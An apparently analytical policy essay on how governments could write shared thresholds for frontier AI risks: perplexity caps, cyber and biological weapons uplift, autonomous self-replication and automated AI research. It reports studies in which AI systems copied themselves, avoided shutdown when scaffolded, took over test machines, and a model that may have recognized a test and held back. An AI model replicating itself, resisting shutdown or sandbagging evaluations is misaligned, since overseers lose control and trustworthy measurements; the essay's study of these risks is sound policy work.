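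*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures as a start. Eight days later, on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold, and perplexity could be used to set those thresholds.

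Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that rises only when a developer has proved its safeguards is still a limit if somebody other than the developer judges the proof.

Perplexity has an advantage over tests of specific abilities because it has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) acknowledges in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But scores are harder to compare across companies because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Scoring every model on the same text, per character rather than per token, would remove part of the problem, but developers would have to keep that text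 out of their training data.

The more basic objection is that perplexity does not measure the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) welcomes the measure as a research tool, for instance to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives the details.

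The first drawback is that a limit on loss can stop the wrong model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz finds the same weakness in OpenAI's own figures, which changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

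Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. They could adjust training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

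Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much a limit would achieve. It compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over directly, since developers under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

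A perplexity cap that halved the speed of progress would still be very useful to anyone who wanted more time for safety research, but it would make a poor capability threshold because models at the same perplexity would become more capable every year. Kaplan suggests also tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what governments care about, but it is much harder to agree on how to measure them, which is the problem perplexity was supposed to avoid. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree on any such scheme.

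### Softening the tradeoff

Setting several levels can help when delegations disagree about how strict a single threshold should be. A government that opposes requiring safeguards when a model first completes an attack might accept a lower level there, with lighter duties. Anterola and colleagues would also track the discovery and exploitation of real software flaws separately from complete attacks, because the two abilities advance at different rates. They suggest using CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks on which the best models in their survey succeeded about 20 percent of the time. However, more levels give delegations more to dispute, and ten attempts are too few to tell closely spaced levels apart.

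The least willing government strongly influences where a common floor is set, which is the problem Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described. A floor is therefore easier to defend as a first agreement than as the final one.

Governments could also agree on a procedure instead of a number. For example, they might agree that testing institutes will choose a new simulated network every six months, and that safeguards will take effect the first time a model completes the test. The threshold would then keep up with the technology without a new treaty. But governments would sign without knowing where the threshold would be in three years, and they would give the institutes considerable power. A fixed description of the ability being tested, such as attacking a well-defended network without human help, would limit how far the institutes could move the threshold.

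A delegation that dislikes a number can accept it more easily if it is set to expire. Given how long AISI's simulations lasted, a year is probably the longest sensible term for a cyber threshold. The agreement should keep the old value in force until governments replace it. Otherwise, a country that wanted no threshold could get its way by refusing to discuss the next one.

The most promising combination is a precise trigger with a mild first consequence, such as a duty to notify other governments, because luck then matters much less. If a model had a 40 percent chance of triggering a ban on release, the developer would find that risk intolerable, and everybody else would object to the 60 percent chance that the model escapes the ban. The same odds are acceptable for a notice that leads to more tests.

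A mild consequence also lets governments set the trigger earlier. They could require notice once a model completes, on average, half of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February 2026, so Anthropic would have had to notify governments two months before any model completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex averaged only about 11 steps that month, so OpenAI would not have had to send a notice about it before GPT-5.5 averaged 22 in April. Governments that shared their notices would still have known from Anthropic's that a model could complete half the steps.

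Notification alone doesn't protect anyone, and a country that has promised only to notify has no further duty once it has sent the notice. Governments should therefore settle what follows a notification when they sign the agreement. A second laboratory could make 50 further attempts within a month, and safeguards would become compulsory if any attempt succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

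## Writing a shared threshold for help with biological weapons

A threshold for help with biological weapons rests on indirect evidence, because nobody can run a biological attack fifty times and count the successes, as anyone with enough computing power can with a simulated cyber attack. It therefore depends more on its wording than a cyber threshold does. The drafter has to decide whom the model helps, what they are trying to make, what help they would have had anyway, how much difference the model makes, and who can access it.

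### Help to whom, and toward what

Companies usually define thresholds by both the skill of the people being helped and the kind of weapon they could make. The Frontier Model Forum gives the examples of people with low or moderate skill making known chemical weapons and highly skilled people making novel biological ones. This creates a lower threshold for novices and known threats, and an upper one for experts and new threats.

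This leaves a gap for a model that is of little use to a beginner but makes a trained biologist far more likely to succeed with a known agent. Under OpenAI's wording, such a model would reach neither level, because the lower one concerns novices and the upper one concerns novel threats or full automation. The gap matters because trained biologists greatly outnumber the specialists who could design something new. A drafter can close it by defining the lower group as people with no experience of weapons work, whatever their general training.

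Skill is also different from money. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors," which covers a biologist working alone at home but perhaps not a rich group with no scientists. Anterola and colleagues read the phrase as implying roughly the same expertise as the other companies' wording, but a developer's lawyers might read it differently.

### Where the wording agrees

The table compares the thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI with the Google DeepMind wording of September 2025, which Anterola and colleagues quote.

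| Threshold | Help to whom | Compared with what | Toward what | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" assistance |
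| Google DeepMind, level 1 | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, upper | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Novel weapons with effects at least as bad as COVID-19 | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Not stated | A highly dangerous novel threat or, with no human involved, a regulated one | Enables development, or completes the whole process |

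The lower thresholds are close enough that one sentence could replace all three. Anterola and colleagues think agreement is easier to reach here than in other areas, but they warn that the thresholds converge only in their wording. Terms such as "significantly," "meaningful" and "severe" leave each company to decide how much help is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because the frameworks gave no measurable conditions for such terms.

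Thresholds with the same wording can differ in effect if they define severe harm differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The compliance document that OpenAI wrote for California and the EU repeats the wording of both biological levels almost exactly, but its definition of severe harm starts at about 50 deaths. A drafter who borrows this wording therefore also has to choose a scale of harm.

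### Where it does not

OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper thresholds cover different capabilities. An AI system that could make a known, regulated threat with no human involved would reach OpenAI's top level but not Anthropic's, which requires a novel weapon. Google DeepMind has no upper level for biology, only level 1 and a lower "tracked" level.

The responses differ even more. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and share policy recommendations with governments. A company that had agreed to halt development would have good reason to resist a broad definition, which a company that had agreed to Anthropic's measures could easily accept.

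The wording of Anthropic's upper threshold has already failed once. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues recount that, in the safety report for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave significant help if those words were read literally. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, arguing that a literal reading missed the danger it had in mind. A month later it changed the text. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) describes the purpose as better tracking "the threat model of concern".

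The new text defines the help more exactly by requiring the model to replace a scarce specialist through the whole process. It also lowers the required harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. A company can make such a correction in weeks, but governments bound by the old sentence would have had to either enforce it literally against most leading models or ignore it.

Company wording may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. An agreement should therefore include its own definition, because if it referred to a company's "High" level, the company could change the agreed threshold by redefining "High".

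Chinese documents are harder to place in the table. The Shanghai framework states no baseline, and the government's draft standard could assign different levels to a general chatbot and a laboratory assistant built on the same model. A Chinese delegation could probably accept the substance of the lower threshold, but someone would have to work out how a finding about a model affects the levels of the applications built on it.

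### What the trials have found

In 2024, the research institute RAND published an early uplift trial that dealt only with planning. According to Anterola and colleagues, some teams planned a biological attack with the help of a language model and others used only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's and people with a viable plan would still have to do the laboratory work.

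In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned the novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

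This is the best evidence so far on what novices can do, but it is easy to overstate. If a model doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, a trial of this size would have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take roughly 870 people. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a decrease in success, no effect and more than a doubling. The models have also improved a good deal since mid-2025.

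Anthropic's trials test more expert help and cover more of the task. According to Anterola and colleagues, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their protocols as participants without it, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set its warning level in advance at a ratio of 2. It later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

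Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for these small trials, so readers can't tell whether 1.97 is really below 2 or even above 1.82. If the uncertainty were 25% in either direction, the figure for Opus 4.5 could be from about 1.5 to 2.5. Opus 4.6 may also have recognized the test and held back.

A ratio of scores also works poorly when the test is too easy. If the control group scores more than 50 out of 100, no model can help people double that score, however good it is. Negotiators who adopt "twice as well" as a threshold therefore also need to agree on how hard the tasks should be.

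The baseline is also difficult to reproduce. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, but a control group that uses the internet today will find AI-generated search answers and web pages. Even if an agreement names a baseline year, the trial protocol has to list the tools that the control group may use.

Results on written tests are much more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in laboratory work. Experts score about 22 percent on it, GPT-4o scored about 30 percent in 2024, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent in April 2026. Models were already outscoring experts on this test before the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices in the lab. A threshold based on the written test would have been crossed years before one based on the trial, which may still not have been crossed.

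### Verdicts when nobody can rule the danger out

Companies have placed models above the lower threshold without showing that the models belong there. This is because a low test score is good evidence that a model cannot help much, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can, since answering questions is only part of making a weapon. When a model scores highly on every test, the company can no longer rule out the danger but has not demonstrated it either. OpenAI's compliance document describes treating such a model as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution," even with no direct evidence.

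OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records such a decision in July 2025, when the company chose to treat the new product as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 the next month, though it said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic had provisionally placed Claude Opus 4 above its own lower threshold in May 2025. Similarly, the Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out in its first report that most of the models it tested had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's level.

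The ratings from autumn 2026 follow the same pattern. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as High in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on tests for the Critical level in biology. In July, Anterola and colleagues had written that published evaluations did not yet use such tests. The biosecurity group SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

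In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as past its lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI replaced a precautionary judgment with a finding. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra had reached it. In biology, no comparable test was available, so in April 2026 OpenAI was still "treating" GPT-5.5 as High, nine months after its first precautionary decision of this kind.

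Precaution adds little burden at the lower level, where it leads to safeguards that the leading companies already have. At the upper level it could stop a company's development work, which gives the company a strong motive to conclude that it can rule the danger out. Governments should want someone outside the company to make that judgment before they agree to a severe response.

A shared threshold also needs a shared rule for handling uncertain evidence. In its policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonize their standards of evidence along with their rules. If one government requires proof that a model helps and another requires proof that it doesn't, both can cite the trial by Hong and colleagues and reach opposite verdicts. Each verdict should at least state whether testers demonstrated the ability, ruled it out, or could do neither. Otherwise, a foreign regulator who reads "High" cannot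 tell whether testers found the ability or were only unable to rule it out.

### Why nobody has set a number

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biology, as they had for cyber attacks, but gave up. They wanted a test that covered the whole task, that several parties accepted, and that left models room to improve. No existing test meets all three conditions.

| Test | Room to improve | Accepted beyond its maker | Covers the whole task |
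|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's laboratory troubleshooting test | Yes | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's expert trials | Not a fixed test | Partly | Nearly |

The other obstacle is that sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that every figure in the expected-harm formula would be an expert's guess, and no later data could correct it. For cybercrime, by contrast, analysts can check each term against records. A European consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on better interviewing methods, which can make the guesses more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

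Anterola and colleagues describe what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of the task, and a computer would combine many versions of those estimates. The threshold would apply if the increase in the overall chance of success exceeded a set ratio, such as 2, "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios." Taken literally, this means that one simulation in ten above the ratio would be enough. It could be misread as requiring nine in ten, which would be a far more lenient rule.

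They would count only help with the stages that now hold attackers back, which mostly involve materials and hands-on skill. They think help with information changes little while those barriers remain. Models already give nearly as much of that help as they can.

That argument works for absolute chances but not for ratios. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting the information right, a 10 percent chance of obtaining the materials and a 4 percent chance of doing the laboratory work, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.2 percent. A model that completely removed the information barrier would raise it to 0.4 percent. More than 99 percent of attempts would still fail, but the chance of success would have doubled. Delegations have to decide whether they care about the high failure rate or the doubling, and a doubling is hard to dismiss for an attack that could kill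 millions.

The physical barriers may not last either. Anterola and colleagues point to AI systems that design experiments, robots that carry them out, and smart glasses that let an AI system coach a person through lab work. Nobody has shown that these tools together are enough to produce a usable weapon, but a threshold that assumes hands-on skill is scarce should have an expiry date.

### Release conditions

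A developer can offer the same model with very different protections, so testers should measure what it can do with its safeguards off and judge the safeguards separately. SecureBio did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, testing several versions, including one without biological safeguards. The versions with full protection refused requests for help in evading screening throughout, but an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

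A regulator who tested only the public product would have missed the weakness, which matters if the filters fail or someone steals the weights. SecureBio first got access on October 26 and issued its final report on November 13, less than three weeks later, so this kind of check is feasible before a release.

The threshold can then stay the same for every kind of release while the duties vary. Security against theft may be enough for internal use. For specialist models, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. Published weights are the hardest case because users can remove the protections. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company publish a model's weights, even above a threshold, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Governments are unlikely to keep a shared threshold for long if each developer is allowed to make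 that judgment alone.

### Agreeing on a threshold without sharing the test

Two governments may accept the same threshold and still refuse to show each other how they test for it. A good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and a government's choice of questions may reveal what it fears or has studied. OpenAI's compliance document states that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Biological research is more open, but the most realistic tests of biological weapons knowledge raise similar problems.

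Some secrecy has the more ordinary purpose of keeping answers out of training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test that OpenAI built from 21 unpublished experimental results supplied by seven academics. The test works only as long as those results stay private.

The easiest remedy is to test models on harmless stand-ins. Turner also describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out simulated laboratory work on three benign organisms. Governments could share tasks like these freely. The tasks measure much of the relevant practical skill but not knowledge specific to weapons, so some testing would still be secret.

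Governments can compare secret tests without exchanging them if each runs its own test on the same openly available models and shares only the scores and verdicts. If one government's test put three of the models over the threshold and another's put none over it, they would know that they were not applying a common threshold, even if the treaty set one. An outside group, such as the American organization SecureBio, could also test for several governments, although the United States and China would hardly accept each other's organizations in that role.

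Publishing the results can also be dangerous. If a public notice identifies a model with published weights as having crossed the threshold, attackers will know which model to download. Notices should therefore go to governments first. Developers also need a confidential way to challenge a result based on questions they have not seen.

### Three draft clauses

A vague clause might read:

> Each party shall ensure appropriate safeguards for AI models that could give significant help in developing biological weapons.

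Almost every government, including those of the United States and China, could sign a threshold of "significant help" with biological weapons, and the leading companies could say that they already comply. But each signatory could decide for itself which models the threshold covers. On the literal reading that Anthropic rejected, "significant help" covers many existing models, while a government that demanded proof from a laboratory trial could say that it covers none.

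A middling clause would settle the comparison and the rule about doubt, but leave the amount of help to judgment:

> A model reaches the lower level if, with its safeguards off, it would meaningfully raise the chance that people with no experience of weapons work could produce a known biological agent capable of killing thousands. The comparison is with the same people using no generative AI. If testing cannot rule out such an increase, the party shall treat the level as reached and record that as the reason. The developer shall show that its safeguards work before offering the model to the public, and shall notify the parties before publishing the model's weights.

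OpenAI and Anthropic could accept most of this, since it resembles what they do now. It would suit the EU, whose code of practice already asks developers to define capability tiers for the same risk. The US government is less certain to sign, because its order of June 2026 covers only cyber risk and avoids mandatory licensing. China's position would probably depend on the notice about weights, because its leading developers publish many of their models. The clause would cover the main OpenAI and Anthropic models since mid-2025. It would probably cover Google's too, unless the company could rule out the danger. Ruling it out is a stricter test than deciding whether a model adds severe expected harm.

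A precise clause would replace judgment with a trial:

> A model reaches the lower level unless a registered trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, that novices using the model complete an agreed set of harmless laboratory tasks at less than twice the rate of novices using the internet alone.

The models of mid-2025 had reached the level by this standard, because the interval Hong and colleagues found extends to 2.62. If the clause instead required proof of a doubling, the same trial would show that the models had not met it. Governments with a precautionary tradition might sign the first version and the United States the second, both believing they had agreed to a factor of two.

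The choice of tasks would matter almost as much, because harder tasks require larger trials. If 5 percent of unaided novices succeed and the model makes no difference, a trial needs about 1,240 people for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. If 30 percent succeed, about 150 people are enough, which is the size of the trial that Hong and colleagues ran. Developers would object to the delay even with a trial of that size. Hong and colleagues' trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models.

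The middling clause is the best of the three for a first agreement. Under it, a developer who thinks the precautionary verdict is wrong could pay for a trial and have the safeguards lifted if the model passed. The companies' definitions of the upper level still describe different dangers, so governments could begin there with a duty to notify one another confidentially when a model meets either definition.

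## Writing a shared threshold for autonomous replication and automated AI research

Negotiators at least know what they want to prevent with biological weapons, which are much older than AI, but they have no such history to draw on for autonomous replication or AI that automates AI research. The Frontier Model Forum groups both under autonomous behavior, which it calls an entirely novel kind of risk with no established methods of assessment. Scientists from China and the West had nevertheless agreed on a limit for both by 2024.

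### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, 24 technical and policy experts in Beijing signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five "red lines." According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The line on replication is that AI systems must not be "able to copy or improve" themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance." It covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it also applies to automated AI research.

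The signatories wanted scientists to turn the red lines into tests before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and countries would need to pass an international audit against the common standards to access global markets.

The sentence about copying is hard to turn into a test because it combines an ability ("able to") with a permission ("without approval"), and approval doesn't change what a model is able to do. The signatories did not specify whether a model crosses the line if a researcher tells it to copy itself, which counts as approval, and it succeeds without assistance.

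They did not define what counts as a copy either. A model might duplicate its files, start a working copy on a computer it already controls, obtain another machine or the money to rent one, or keep its copies running while people try to shut them down. A 2024 model might have had some of these very different abilities and not others.

### Had models already crossed it?

Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ten times each. A trial counted as a success if the system started a live copy that worked the same way and did not depend on the original. The Llama system succeeded in five trials and the Qwen system in nine.

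The researchers had told the systems to replicate on a computer the systems already had. The systems did not need to find or pay for a machine, or hide from anyone. In a separate test of shutdown avoidance, the researchers had added code that, on receiving a shutdown signal, instructed the system to replicate before shutting down. That test showed that a person could use replication to keep a system running, but not that a system would try to survive without being told to.

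A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. Its definition still required only that a system copy itself onto a device it had access to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on separate parts of the task and reported minimal risk. Pan and colleagues objected that neither company had published enough about the software around its models for others to repeat the tests.

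The UK AI Security Institute also divided autonomous replication into parts. Its RepliBench tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy on them and keeping it there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

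The two groups' results also differ on which part of replication is hard. In the British tests, models did best at obtaining computers and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. But the Fudan systems installed working copies with older and weaker models. The British tasks were presumably harder. Testers who divide replication into parts therefore won't reach a common verdict unless they also agree on how difficult each part should be.

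A model can also score well on each stage of replication and still often fail at the whole task. If it had an independent 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. But a program that usually fails may still spread if it can keep trying. With ten attempts, this one would make 1.3 copies on average, and if each copy did as well before anyone removed it, their number would grow. As with an infectious disease, sustained spread depends on whether each copy produces more than one successor on average. None of these tests measures that, partly because the answer depends on how quickly defenders respond.

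### The verdicts of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, took a similar view to the British institute. It described uneven performance on replication tasks and judged that the systems of the time could not combine the abilities needed for a loss of control, over long periods and in real environments.

In the same month, the Shanghai AI Lab published a new test of self-replication, which Liu and colleagues define as putting a model's weights, code and operating environment onto other machines without human supervision. They told an AI agent to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. Of the 21 model variants, all from 2024 or 2025, most started extra copies, but only seven ever set up a separate installation that the process could not reach. The best variant did so in 70 percent of attempts.

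The agents already controlled the computers they ran on, so this test too was narrower than the lab's definition. It also resembled ordinary maintenance, since many online services add copies of themselves when demand rises. A shared threshold has to exclude this kind of routine copying, or it will cover software that nobody considers dangerous.

The most complete demonstration came in May. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed models taking over machines they had not been given, installing working copies there and, in some runs, having the copies repeat the process. The targets were deliberately easy. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in about four-fifths of the attempts it did not refuse, but it had no access to its own weights and installed an open model instead. This would not count under the Fudan definition,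 which requires a copy to have the same functions as the original, but it would still worry anyone trying to remove the copies.

| Test | What counted as success | What the system already had | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 and 2025 | A live, separate copy | The target computer | Some systems had crossed the line |
| UK institute, to 2025 | Each part, scored separately | Depended on the task | Unlikely to succeed in the real world |
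| Shanghai AI Lab, 2026 | A separate installation that survived cutbacks | Control of the computers | Most models failed at the last stage |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | A working copy on a machine the model had to take over | Easy targets | Models could do it in a test network |

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the disagreement between the Fudan study and RepliBench. Three of them graded each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated the Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it, which gave a combined verdict of "speculative" under their scoring rules.

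That verdict is too pessimistic about what the studies established. Both can be right, since a model that can start a copy on its own computer may well be unable to obtain another computer and stay on it. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out those that did best in the May 2026 demonstration. A more lasting point from Uuk and colleagues is that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under real conditions. A threshold that required proof from outside a laboratory would therefore apply only after an escape.

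Differences in definitions explain the disagreement better than regulatory culture does, since the verdicts don't divide along national lines. Seven months after Fudan's announcement, the Shanghai AI Lab, which is in the same city, reported that no model it tested had passed a red line.

Company frameworks offer little help in setting a shared threshold for replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally used replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards in its policy, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also downgraded it, to a research subject. As a result, neither company has to state in a system card whether a new model has crossed a replication threshold.

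### One scale for automated AI research

AI systems that speed up AI research could shorten the time available to prepare for every other danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for this, and Anterola and colleagues quote the wording:

- Anthropic's threshold applies when it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate without significant help from AI, and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase.
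- OpenAI's refers to a model that delivers a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months."
- Google DeepMind's refers to a model that has helped make progress accelerate substantially from historical rates.

Anthropic's "double" means two years' progress in one, which is more demanding than it sounds because progress compounds. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times as effective, not 18. Doubling researchers' output might not be enough to achieve this.

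Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that they think all three companies have implicitly accepted. A developer crosses the threshold when its progress is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months. They would measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a company's models score *C*₁ at time *t*₁ and *C*₂ at time *t*₂, the rate of progress is

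*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least 5 times *r*₀, its rate during a fixed period in the past. The period has to be fixed because a moving baseline would rise as the company sped up, so a company that accelerated gradually might never cross the threshold.

A fivefold speedup and a twofold speedup can amount to the same gain if they last for different lengths of time. A company that doubles its rate of progress for a year makes (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year of extra progress. A company that multiplies its rate by five for three months also makes (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 year of extra progress. This assumes that "several months" means three, and that both companies' baseline periods had the same rate of progress.

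### The Mythos calculation

For example, Anthropic published Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6, so the three-month minimum rules out comparing the two. The calculation instead uses Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

| Models compared | Rise in score | Days | Points per year | Multiple of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier trend) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
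| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, but even if every score were off by a point in whichever direction changed the ratio most, the ratio would be between 2.1 and 3.4, still below five. The scores also come from Anthropic's own choice of benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's published figures.

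The ratio is above Anthropic's own figure of two, but it covers four and a half months instead of a year. At the earlier rate, Anthropic's score would have risen 6 points in 134 days. It rose 16 points, 10 more than that. Both the twofold and the fivefold threshold imply a full year of extra progress, which would be 16.4 points, so Anthropic had made about 60 percent of the extra progress needed.

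### November 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. It said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that the judgment was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

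Neither announcement would have triggered the fivefold rule. Five times the earlier trend is 82 points a year, so Anthropic's score would have had to rise about 20 points in three months. METR's estimate of a doubling is far below that. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, which is below Critical, the level its fivefold figure applies to.

Anterola and colleagues can defend setting the threshold this high because they intend it as a common floor, which every company has to be able to accept. Anthropic was free to act at a doubling, and it did. They also want outsiders to be able to check the result, which is an advantage over Anthropic's method. Nobody outside a company can verify what it expects, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

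But the proposed floor is too weak even as a common denominator. The twofold and fivefold thresholds produce the same extra progress only if a company sustains exactly those rates for the specified periods. A company that ran at four times the earlier trend for a year would make three extra years of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, and still not cross the floor. The floor also omits the forward-looking parts of the companies' thresholds. Anthropic's wording includes progress it expects, and OpenAI's framework lists a superhuman AI research scientist as a leading indicator of the same danger.

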